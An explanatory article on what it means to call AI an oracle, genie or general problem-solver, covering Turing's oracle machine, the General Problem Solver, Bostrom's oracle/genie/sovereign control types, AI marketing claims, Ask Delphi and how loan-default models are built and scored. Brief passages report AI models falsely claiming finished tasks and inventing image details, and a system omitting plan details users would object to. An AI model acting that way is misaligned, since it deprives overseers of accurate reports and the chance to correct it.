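# AI models as oracles and general problem-solvers: how they are marketed, how they differ from predictive models, and how far people should trust them

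## What does it mean to call an AI system an oracle, a genie or a problem-solver?

Oracle framing means presenting or treating an artificial intelligence (AI) system as an all-knowing authority whose answers need no checking. People also describe AI systems as genies, fortune tellers and general problem-solvers. Most of these names are much older than today's chatbots, and some have exact technical meanings. In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that the mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1939. In writing on AI safety, it is a system that answers questions and does nothing else. In ordinary speech, it is a source of hidden knowledge, often about the future. People who call a chatbot an oracle rarely say which sense they mean, and a chatbot that fits one sense may not fit the others.

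### Models, training and prediction

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in a simple model to many billions in a large one. Training means setting those numbers from examples. A bank might take the records of 50,000 old loans and run an algorithm that gradually adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come as close as possible to what happened to each loan. The bank can then enter a new applicant's details and get an estimated chance of default. This is a predictive model, meaning a statistical model that estimates one defined quantity from given inputs.

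Statisticians call such an estimate a prediction. They use the word for an estimate of any value that the person using the model does not have, whether or not it concerns the future. A model that reads an X-ray predicts whether a bone is broken, even though any break happened before the X-ray was taken. A forecast is a narrower kind of prediction, a probability or value stated for an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as next month's election. Unlike the X-ray reading, the bank's estimate is a forecast as well as a prediction.

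Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also predict in the statistical sense. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in text that someone has already written. People who say these systems "just predict", a common remark, are therefore describing how they work, which is not evidence for or against their ability to forecast events.

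### What people sought from oracles

The most famous ancient oracle was the priestess at Delphi in Greece, who entered a trance and delivered answers from Apollo, the god of prophecy. In *The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari place Delphi among many similar practices across societies and religions. People turned to them with hard questions that ordinary human judgement could not settle. Many such questions are about what to do, and an answer can be useful to the person asking without containing a forecast.

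Many forms of divination don't involve a prophet. In the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu practice, the person asking holds a question in mind and puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid. A fixed counting rule then leads to a verse from the *Ramcharitmanas*, a sixteenth-century retelling of the *Ramayana* epic, which the person takes as the answer. In Christian bibliomancy, the person opens the Bible at random and interprets the passage they find. These answers look impartial because nobody chose them. Keane and Tewari argue that oracles and chatbots both get part of their authority from the fact that people can't see where their answers come from. Researchers had already alluded to the comparison in 2021, when they gave the name Ask Delphi to a website that answered moral questions.

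The Ram Shalaka procedure, however, doesn't use the question. The verse depends only on where the finger lands, and the person asking has to connect it to the problem alone. A chatbot computes its reply from the words of the question, so the reply is usually on topic. It is also often specific enough to be wrong, which means people can check it in a way they can't check a verse.

### Turing's oracle machine

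Turing borrowed the word "oracle" for a far more exact idea. In 1936 he had described an idealised computer that follows a finite table of instructions, and had proved that no such machine can answer certain questions correctly in every case. One of them is whether a machine, given its description, will go on printing figures for ever.

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1939) then asked what would follow if mathematicians had some unspecified means of answering a whole class of such questions, namely whether a given calculable function equals zero for infinitely many whole numbers. This class covers a good deal of mathematics. Turing noted that it includes Fermat's last theorem and showed that it includes the Riemann hypothesis, both of which were unproved at the time. A mathematician may find a proof that settles any one of these questions, but no single mechanical procedure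 can settle them all.

Turing imagined a means of solving number-theoretic problems and called it "a kind of oracle". He said nothing about its nature except that "it cannot be a machine". He then described a computer with access to one. It follows its table of instructions like any other computer, except in one special state, where it sends a formula to the oracle. It then continues in one of two ways, depending on whether the answer is yes or no.

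Even these stronger machines cannot answer every question. For example, no machine with an oracle can determine, for every machine with an oracle, whether it prints 0s and 1s for ever. If one could, it could also work through a numbered list of all the machines that do. From that list, one could build a new machine with an oracle whose first figure is the opposite of machine 1's first figure, whose second figure is the opposite of machine 2's second figure, and so on. The new machine also prints for ever, so it must be on the list itself, say as number 40. Its fortieth figure would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

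Turing meant his oracle as a mathematical tool, not as a design for a real device. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* explains that it lets logicians ask what would become computable if they already had the answers to some uncomputable problem. The same account mentions a more speculative reading, in which the oracle stands for the intuition people use when they see that a statement is true although a given formal system cannot prove it. On either reading, a chatbot is not an oracle in Turing's sense, because a language model runs on ordinary computers and can work out only what they can compute. Turing's oracle is also infallible by definition, but it answers only one class of mathematical questions.

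### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes its overall organisation. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *GPS* describes a "grandiose" ambition to build a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. The chapter also quotes Simon's announcement that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

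The General Problem Solver (GPS) uses a method later called means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference between them, looks up an operation that tends to reduce that kind of difference, and applies it. Then it compares again. If the operation does not fit the current state, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the state until it does. A long problem becomes a branching tree of goals and subgoals.

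Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, walks through a small puzzle in logic. The program starts with the statement "R, and if not P then Q". It has to turn this into "Q or P, and R", using only permitted rewriting rules. A successful route goes like this:

1. R stands at the front of the starting statement and at the end of the goal. A rule allows the two sides of an "and" to change places, which gives "if not P then Q, and R".
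2. The left side now has an "if … then" where the goal has an "or". Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "P or Q, and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The two sides of an "or" may also change places, which gives "Q or P, and R", and the program has reached its goal.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) used a loop of comparing, choosing and applying that contains nothing specific to logic, which was a real achievement for the 1950s. But a programmer had to supply what Newell called a task environment before GPS could start on a puzzle. For logic, this meant the rewriting rules, a list of differences to look for, a table connecting each difference to the rules that might reduce it, and routines for comparing two expressions. The task environment took up about 2,100 words of computer memory, compared with 4,700 for the general core.

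The version that Newell documented had only two completed task environments, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which two groups must cross a river by boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The program could not handle both in exactly the same way. Boat trips were awkward to express in the form that suited logical rules, so the puzzle needed a special routine to carry out the moves.

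Newell acknowledged that the name GPS reflected partly "an aspiration" to handle a wide range of tasks, and partly the fact that much of the program's organisation did not depend on the task. Although the program was organised that way in 1963, handling a wide range of tasks was still an aspiration. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he later concentrated increasingly on the limitations and inflexibilities of GPS and related programs, which stood in the way of a general theory of the mind.

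GPS could work on a problem only when "given a suitable description", and people had to do much of the thinking to write one. They decided what counted as an object, a move and a relevant difference. Language models have largely removed this barrier, because a user can describe a tax question or a broken program in everyday English and nobody has to write a task environment first. "General problem-solver" therefore describes a language model much better than it described GPS, at least in the range of problems the system will attempt, though that range doesn't show how often it solves them correctly.

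### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the words in yet another way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about how people might keep control of machines far more capable than they are. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool differs from the other types mainly because it doesn't pursue goals of its own.

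None of these definitions requires great intelligence. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic. One member of the reading group suggested industrial robots as present-day genies and automated trading systems as sovereigns. According to the summary, an AI with an ordinary office job would also be a sovereign.

Bostrom's types differ more in how people control them than in what they can ultimately achieve. A genie could build a bridge, while an oracle could supply blueprints for people to build it. With an oracle, somebody can look at the blueprints before construction starts. A genie might offer a similar check by describing what it is about to do and waiting for approval, but *Superintelligence 15* raises the problem that a powerful system's plans may be too large to describe in full, so it has to select what to mention. If it has misunderstood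 what its user cares about, it may leave out a detail the user would have objected to. Approving plans also takes time, which gives people a reason to require approval less often.

A system that only answers questions may still be unsafe, since people can misuse a correct answer. The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued that a superintelligent oracle would need goals to decide how to think, because it would have to plan what to find out and search an enormous space of possible answers for a good one. Trying to answer well would itself be a goal, even if it did not look like one from outside.

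This objection has less force against a simple chatbot, which gets most of its ability from earlier training. It applies more to recent systems that plan research, run searches and work through many steps before they reply. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, partly supports the objection by classing oracles as a subtype of genie. It also describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness. People might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but Arbital's contributors could not see how to use that ability "to save the world".

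The magazine Quillette (2024) matched oracles to question-and-answer systems like ChatGPT, genies to custom versions of ChatGPT that can act, and tools to most other existing AI. That is a reasonable first approximation. A chatbot that answers questions with text is close to Bostrom's oracle, and the bank's loan model is a tool. An agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it take a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages, is closer to a genie because it receives a task, works on it and stops. If its owner instead gives it a standing objective, like keeping a website running, and rarely checks on it, it starts to resemble a sovereign. *Superintelligence 15* describes the line between genies and sovereigns as fine, and for agents it often depends on how long the owner leaves them unsupervised.

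The same language model can answer questions in a chat window for one customer and run as an agent for another. Bostrom's labels therefore apply to a particular set-up, including its permissions and connections, rather than to the model itself.

The genie comparison also has a popular version, which is about wording. In *AIs are genies*, Berens prefers comparing AI to genies rather than to the murderous machines of science fiction. Genies are powerful but confined to lamps and rings, as AI systems are to hardware and software, and genie stories tend to be about a badly phrased wish. Berens reads them as stories about prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests to an AI system. This is good advice about being specific, but the comparison is a little unfair to current chatbots, because they can ask what the user meant and Berens's genie never does.

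### Three claims in one word

Calling a chatbot an oracle can mean that it only answers questions, that it knows everything, or that it can predict the future. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether a system only answers questions depends on what it is connected to, not on how good its answers are. An engineer can find out by checking whether the software can send email, spend money or change files.

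Nobody could confirm the claim that a system knows everything, and a single wrong answer would refute it. In practice, researchers test something weaker, such as the share of questions with known answers that the system gets right. A high score is more informative about similar questions than about questions that nobody thought to include or whose answers have changed since the developers trained the model.

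Claims about the future are the slowest to check. Someone has to record the forecasts in advance, wait for the events, and compare the two over many cases, because one striking success may be luck. A system can forecast well while knowing little else. A weather model, for example, can give a useful chance of rain tomorrow but cannot answer questions about history. A system can also know a lot and forecast poorly, so when a chatbot passes a medical examination, that is good evidence of how well it handles medical questions but hardly any evidence of whether it can forecast the next election.

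## How do companies present their models, and how have the claims held up?

AI companies compare their products with experts and rarely call them oracles. The comparison is usually with experts in every subject at once, which comes close to claiming that the product knows everything. Chief executives speaking on stage tend to make the boldest comparisons, while their companies' written announcements often contain figures that support a more modest claim.

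### An expert in anything

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", as Pique Newsmagazine reported. He had already told journalists that GPT-3 was like a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student, and that GPT-5 was the first model that really felt like an expert in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

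Taken literally, the comparison is strange, because a PhD shows deep knowledge of only one narrow subject. Altman was also describing how talking to the model feels, and a model can seem expert to someone who doesn't know enough to notice its mistakes. In *GPT-5*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes the psychologist Jonathan Shedler, who had read a summary of his own paper written by Grok, a rival chatbot. The summary reversed the paper's main finding and gave a number that appears nowhere in it. Shedler wrote that AI seems to know everything until it reaches a topic "where you have firsthand knowledge".

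The written announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), also promises "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", but it includes test results. GPT-5 scored 94.6 per cent on a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students and 46.2 per cent on a set of difficult health questions. On OpenAI's internal test of professional work, which covers more than 40 occupations including law, logistics and engineering, it was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". Experts did better in the other half, so although the result is remarkable for one program, it is a much weaker claim than "expert in anything".

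The announcement is less clear about how often GPT-5 is wrong. With web search on, its answers were about 45 per cent less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-4o, an older model. When it took extra time to reason, its answers were about 80 per cent less likely to contain one than those of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. Both figures are relative, so readers can't work out GPT-5's error rate from them without knowing how often the older models erred.

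OpenAI also measured what it calls deception, which includes a model wrongly reporting that it has finished a task. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, this happened in 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning responses, down from 4.8 per cent for o3. In a separate test, researchers removed the images from questions about them. The o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI's own tests therefore show a large improvement, but they also show that the new model it presented as an expert sometimes made things up.

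### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The phrase sums up a definition from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes an AI model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can use a computer as a remote worker would and spend days or weeks on a task by itself. Millions of copies could run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei specifies that the model "does not just passively answer questions", so in Bostrom's terms it is closer to a genie than to an oracle.

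This is a forecast about a future level of AI, not a description of any product. Amodei wrote that such AI could be as little as one or two years away or considerably further off, and that he was assuming only "a decent chance" of the shorter time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which is news coverage rather than company marketing, left out this hedge and reported his strong belief that the world would "face the stark reality" of such AI within a year or two.

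Amodei's essay is mostly a warning about risks. But when the head of an AI company warns, even sincerely, that the industry may soon build something smarter than a Nobel laureate, investors and customers also hear that the technology may be extremely valuable.

### Magic, sparkles and small print

Altman and Amodei are only two people, and journalists choose which of their sentences to print. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) studied companies' own publicity more systematically. They collected 53 promotional YouTube videos, dating from August 2022 to July 2024, for 29 products that designers and other creative workers might use, including chatbots, image generators and coding tools. They mostly used companies' official channels and chose videos by number of views, leaving out tutorials and influencer advertisements.

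They cut the videos into 248 segments and tagged the words, images and persuasive techniques in each. One researcher worked through 20 of the videos and drew up 67 codes, which are short labels for what a segment does. The team merged and pruned these, and the same researcher applied the revised list to the remaining videos. Of the 53 codes that survived, the team classed 37 as hype and 16 as responsible communication. It then grouped the hype codes into six patterns:

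| Pattern | Videos (of 53) | What the advertisement does |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Hides how the product works, inflates its performance, leaves out risks or calls it magic |
| Democratise AI | 23 | Promises that anyone can do skilled work, or that workers can hand over dull tasks |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Presents the product as the start of a revolutionary future, or promotes unfinished features |
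| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Gives the product a human role, such as partner or muse |
| AI washing | 11 | Borrows ChatGPT's reputation, offers AI as a cure for every task, or compares it unfairly with other tools |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Suggests that people who don't adopt AI will fall behind |

The "Mystify AI" category, which includes 50 of the 53 videos, is very wide. A video can fall into it by leaving out risks, and Zhu and colleagues link the high count to how few videos disclosed any. The count doesn't mean that 50 videos called a product magic. The claim closest to "expert in anything" is that AI is a universal solution. This is one of three tactics under AI washing, so at most 11 videos made the claim in the form the researchers were looking for.

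Most of the videos mixed hype with plain information. In 17, the company disclosed technical details, such as how the product works or what its settings do, but only eight included a statement about safety, compliance or restricted uses. The sample covers English-language material about creative tools and ends a year before GPT-5. It is good evidence of how companies sold the first wave of these products, but weaker evidence of how AI is advertised in 2026.

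Companies convey much of their message through product names and small visual cues. The design company Canva sells a set of AI tools as "Magic Studio", and a tool for the design program Figma is called "Magician". Some advertisements show sparkles around a highlighted "generate" button. Others call the product a "copilot", "assistant" or "companion". Zhu and colleagues count "copilot" as hype because it gives software a human role. Even so, it is a more useful name than "magic" for a system that makes mistakes, because it implies that the user is a pilot who can take over, whereas "magic" implies that the user isn't supposed to see how the system works.

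Companies usually make their warnings much less prominent than their promises. One advertisement has "the best Windows ever" in bold type and, in tiny, pale text, a note that the screen is simulated and features may vary. A warning that a product is not for medical use also appears in tiny print. In GPT-5's launch announcement, the statement that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional" appears well below the headline about expert-level intelligence. ChatGPT's chat window has long carried a short notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is accurate, but it is the same under every answer, so it can't help users tell which answers are doubtful.

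### Ask Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, made the most direct use of oracle imagery when it put a demonstration called Ask Delphi online on 14 October 2021. A visitor typed in an action, such as ignoring a phone call from the boss, and the system replied with a short moral verdict, such as "it's bad". The site received 3 million unique queries in a few weeks, according to GeekWire.

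The researchers built Delphi by further training an existing language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgement on 92.8 per cent of situations it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. Delphi could also take context into account. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong.

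Visitors soon found flaws in Delphi's answers. It rejected genocide, for example, but approved of it when somebody added "if it makes everybody happy". It accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but called $15 billion wasteful. GeekWire reported that Delphi was a little over 80 per cent accurate outside the laboratory.

Many people thought the institute was trying to build a new moral authority. Yejin Choi, a senior research manager at AI2, called this "an irrational response" and compared Delphi to a child learning right from wrong, whom nobody would treat as an authority. The institute nevertheless added a disclaimer within days. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) quotes its explanation that Delphi's responses were "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers". Soon after adding the disclaimer, the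 institute made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything, according to an article by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan for the Carnegie Council. The researchers also stated that nobody should use the model or the demonstration for moral advice.

The disclaimer describes the system well. In effect, Delphi predicted how a group of American crowdworkers would judge a situation. But its on-screen answer was "it's wrong", with no mention of the crowdworkers, so a reader could easily mistake a prediction about their opinions for a ruling.

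In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues made the same complaint about the name Delphi. They argued that a model trained on people's judgements could be expected only to mimic those people, but the allusion to the oracle suggested "an inherent and generalizable sense of ethics". They also rejected the designers' defence that Delphi merely describes what people think, arguing that a system that tells users what is wrong is prescribing, whatever data it learned from. Allen and Karlan called Delphi a "hyperbolically named moral oracle" and worried that ordinary users might never discover its flaws, because they would not be trying to trick the site.

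Choi was right that a system can make moral judgements without becoming an authority, but it is hard to call the public's reaction irrational, because the institute had named its system after an oracle and invited people to ask it questions. In December 2021, AI2 (2021) was still telling newsletter readers that Delphi could suggest moral judgements about "any situation a user describes".

The project's later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same 92.8 per cent accuracy but is much more careful about what it claims. It describes a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and it notes that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white.

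### Why companies claim generality

Unlike AI2, which was running a research demonstration, companies have products to sell, and a general product has more buyers than a specialised one. Training a major new model can take months or years and billions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. Once a company has paid for a model that can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test, it can offer the same model to lawyers, programmers and patients. OpenAI released GPT-5 to free users and subscribers on the same day, and planned to give businesses and universities access a week later. "Anything, any area you need" is a slogan for all these groups, and for the 700 million people who, by Altman's count, used ChatGPT each week.

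Companies also have investors to persuade. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when GPT-5 came out (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). The company was trying to raise huge sums for chips and data centres, and Pique Newsmagazine notes that it had long presented each advance as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a technology that would surpass humans at economically valuable work. Investors at that price are paying largely for products that don't exist yet, so a company has good reason to describe its current model as progress towards them. Some marketing scholars defend a degree of hype, arguing that a new technology needs it to attract money and allies.

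Competition also encourages companies to use slogans like "PhD-level". Fortune (2025) observed on the day of the launch that even the leading company in generative AI doesn't stay ahead for long. The slogan is easy to remember, while a lead of a few points on a benchmark is hard to explain to the public and may last only a few months. But the slogan also raises expectations, which can hurt the company if people try the product and are disappointed.

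### What users found in GPT-5

Within hours of GPT-5's release, users began testing the claim that it was an expert in anything. It counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Sherwood News reported that GPT-5 included Indiana and Illinois in a list of US states with an R in their names. When The Journal asked the chatbot whether it was ChatGPT-5, it replied that it was running on GPT-4o.

The spelling mistakes probably occur because language models process text as tokens rather than letters, so "blueberry" may reach the model as one or two units that don't show the individual b's. A model can get round this by writing out the letters one at a time before counting, but it may skip that step when it answers quickly.

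Performance also depended on the format of the answer. Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* discusses a test in which the technology site The Register asked GPT-5 to draw a timeline of all the US presidents. The picture showed only 26, with the years out of order and many invented names. But when the writer at Language Log asked for a text list of the states with their capitals and areas, the list was perfect.

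OpenAI blamed part of the trouble on a fault in GPT-5's router, the software that was supposed to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. Altman said that this "autoswitcher" had been down for much of a day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". According to Axios, the company restored access to older models, promised more use of the reasoning mode and planned to show users more clearly which model was answering.

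The fault explains some bad answers, but the launch slogan had a problem even when the router worked, because one product name covered models of quite different ability. Free users who reached their usage limit moved to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, so the quality of the answers they got could change during an afternoon.

Opinions of GPT-5 itself were more mixed than the jokes suggest. The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* (2025) reported that the developer Simon Willison, who had early access, called it "my new favourite model" and "competent". Marcus, who thought the launch overhyped, conceded that it was "not a terrible model". Expectations fell more sharply, with the odds on the betting site Polymarket that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August dropping from 75 per cent to 14 per cent in an hour.

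One wrong count of b's refutes the claim that GPT-5 is an "expert in anything", but it is little evidence of how often GPT-5 was wrong, because people share the funniest failures and rarely post correct answers. Marcus drew a much larger conclusion, arguing that simply scaling models up no longer produced much progress. He also asked how AI could invent new science when it couldn't accurately report existing science.

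### Mathematics and ciphers in 2026

Marcus's question got an answer in mathematics on 6 October 2026, fourteen months after the GPT-5 launch, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof step by step (Xena Project, *… and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Proving unsolved theorems was one of the abilities in Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI, so at least that part of his "country of geniuses" has been achieved.

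General-purpose models did well on historical ciphers in the same season. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September.

These results are strong evidence for the "general problem-solver" description. The General Problem Solver needed a hand-written task environment for each kind of puzzle, but OpenAI's model received about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The people working on ciphers used models that were not built for codebreaking. In both cases the systems solved problems that human specialists had failed to solve, which goes well beyond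 attempting a wide range of tasks.

Such success doesn't settle how far to trust an everyday answer. OpenAI posted results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 per cent. That is a good yield for mathematicians, because they can check the proofs and ignore the failures. Cipher solutions are also easy to check, since a wrong key usually produces gibberish instead of a readable letter. But somebody who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together sees one answer and has no comparable test, and they may be asking because they can't judge the answer themselves.

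Everyday reliability therefore needs to be measured separately, ideally by outside researchers who take a large sample of ordinary questions and have people who know the subject mark the answers. The figures OpenAI published in 2025 from real ChatGPT use are closer to this than any mathematics result, although the company was assessing its own product.

Calling a model "PhD-level" encourages people to skip that step. It is reasonable to assume that a person who can prove a new theorem can also count the letters in a word, because people with the harder skill nearly always have the easier one. Language models don't follow this pattern reliably. OpenAI advertised a score of 94.6 per cent in competition mathematics for one product, but in the week of its launch the product counted an extra b in "blueberry".

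## How does a classical predictive model work, and how well has it predicted?

A bank's loan model is meant to do much less than a chatbot whose maker calls it an expert in anything. It produces a number that answers one question, and within a few years the bank can compare that number with what the borrower did. That makes the model much easier to check than the chatbot, but not necessarily accurate, and companies and governments have oversold predictive models too.

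### Building a model from old cases

Most predictive models are built with supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases with known outcomes. A bank that wants to predict loan defaults, for example, first has to define "default", which might mean falling three months behind on payments within two years of taking out the loan.

A poor definition of what to predict can produce a model that is accurate about the wrong thing. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ImpactPro, which the health company Optum sold for finding patients with serious medical needs. The model actually predicted healthcare costs, which are easy to look up. But people who have trouble getting care may cost little even when they are very ill.

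The bank then collects labelled cases. Each old loan gets a row with the facts the bank had when it decided whether to lend, plus a label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. The bank has to leave out facts from after the decision. If the rows include letters from debt collectors, the model will look accurate on old loans but predict poorly for new applicants, who haven't had any letters yet.

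Next, the algorithm fits the model to these cases. One common type of model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. With invented numbers, the bank's formula might be:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 1.5 × (missed payment) − 0.02 × (months in current job)

"Missed payment" is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and 0 otherwise. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula uses log-odds because they can be any number, positive or negative, and still convert to a probability between 0 and 1.

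Take an applicant with one missed payment and 25 months in the same job:

1. The log-odds are −2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.0.
2. The odds are e to the power of −1.0, or about 0.37.
3. The probability is 0.37 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 27 per cent.

Without the missed payment, the log-odds would be −2.5 and the probability about 8 per cent.

The algorithm finds the weights that minimise the average loss over all the old loans. The loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the outcomes. Logistic regression normally uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For this applicant the loss is 0.31 if the loan is repaid and 1.31 if it isn't, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The algorithm finds the weight of 1.5 for missed payments without being told that they matter, because borrowers who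 had missed payments defaulted more often.

### Testing it

A flexible model can fit coincidences in the data, such as a run of defaults among people whose surnames begin with K. The bank therefore sets aside some of the old loans before fitting and tests the model on those. If the bank tries hundreds of models, it needs one set of held-out loans to choose the best model and another to score it, because part of the chosen model's lead on the first set will be luck.

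The test is often scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. If the applicant with a 27 per cent chance defaults, the squared gap is (1 − 0.27)², or about 0.53. If the applicant repays, it is (0 − 0.27)², or about 0.07. Lower is better, so the model does well on this loan if the applicant repays, but a single loan is very little evidence of whether 27 per cent was right.

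Over many loans, the score rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose 27 of every 100 such applicants default. A model that gives each of them a 27 per cent chance of default scores about 0.20 on average. A model that gives each of them 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one that gives each of them zero scores 0.27. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use the same score for people and AI systems.

The bank should also check calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often borrowers actually default. Of the held-out applicants to whom the model gave about a 27 per cent chance of default, about 27 per cent should have defaulted. But a well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell a safe applicant from a risky one. If a tenth of all borrowers default, for example, a model that gives everyone a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated.

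Researchers often measure how well a model tells cases apart with the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the chance that it gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who didn't default. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Finally, somebody has to monitor the model after launch, because conditions can change and no longer match the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a problem with the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. The tool draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Its risk thresholds are therefore far too strict there, and courts detain too many people.

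### What 27 per cent promises

The model's 27 per cent is an estimate for a group. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls people "observationally identical" if they have the same values on every input. It shows that predicting one person's outcome is mathematically the same task as estimating the average outcome among everyone observationally identical to that person. Our applicant's group is everyone with a missed payment and 25 months in a job, including both people who are about to inherit a house and people who are about to lose their job.

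These predictions have two sources of error. The model may have the group's average wrong, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error. More data or a better algorithm can reduce it. The person may also differ from the group's average, which they call irreducible error because no algorithm can remove it without different inputs or a different question. A bank that knew the true default rate was exactly 27 per cent would still not know which applicants would default.

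The prediction's accuracy also depends on conditions that the number doesn't show. New applicants have to resemble the old borrowers, and the economy has to affect them in a similar way. The inputs have to keep the same meaning, which they may not if the bank starts counting a payment as missed after ten days instead of thirty. Nearly all lending data also has a gap, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans.

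### The Fragile Families Challenge

The loan model has two inputs. In 2017, a group of sociologists and computer scientists tested whether thousands of inputs and hundreds of experts would produce much better predictions.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They had also spoken to teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. The data from age 15 were not yet public, so the project's organisers could ask outsiders to predict them.

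Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams could check their predictions against some of the hidden outcomes during the competition, but the organisers withheld the rest until the end.

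They scored the 160 valid entries with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every family. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. A score of 0.05 means the model reduced the squared error by about 5 per cent.

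The organisers also built a simple benchmark with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. All the teams had trouble predicting results for the same few children, usually those whose results were unusually high or low.

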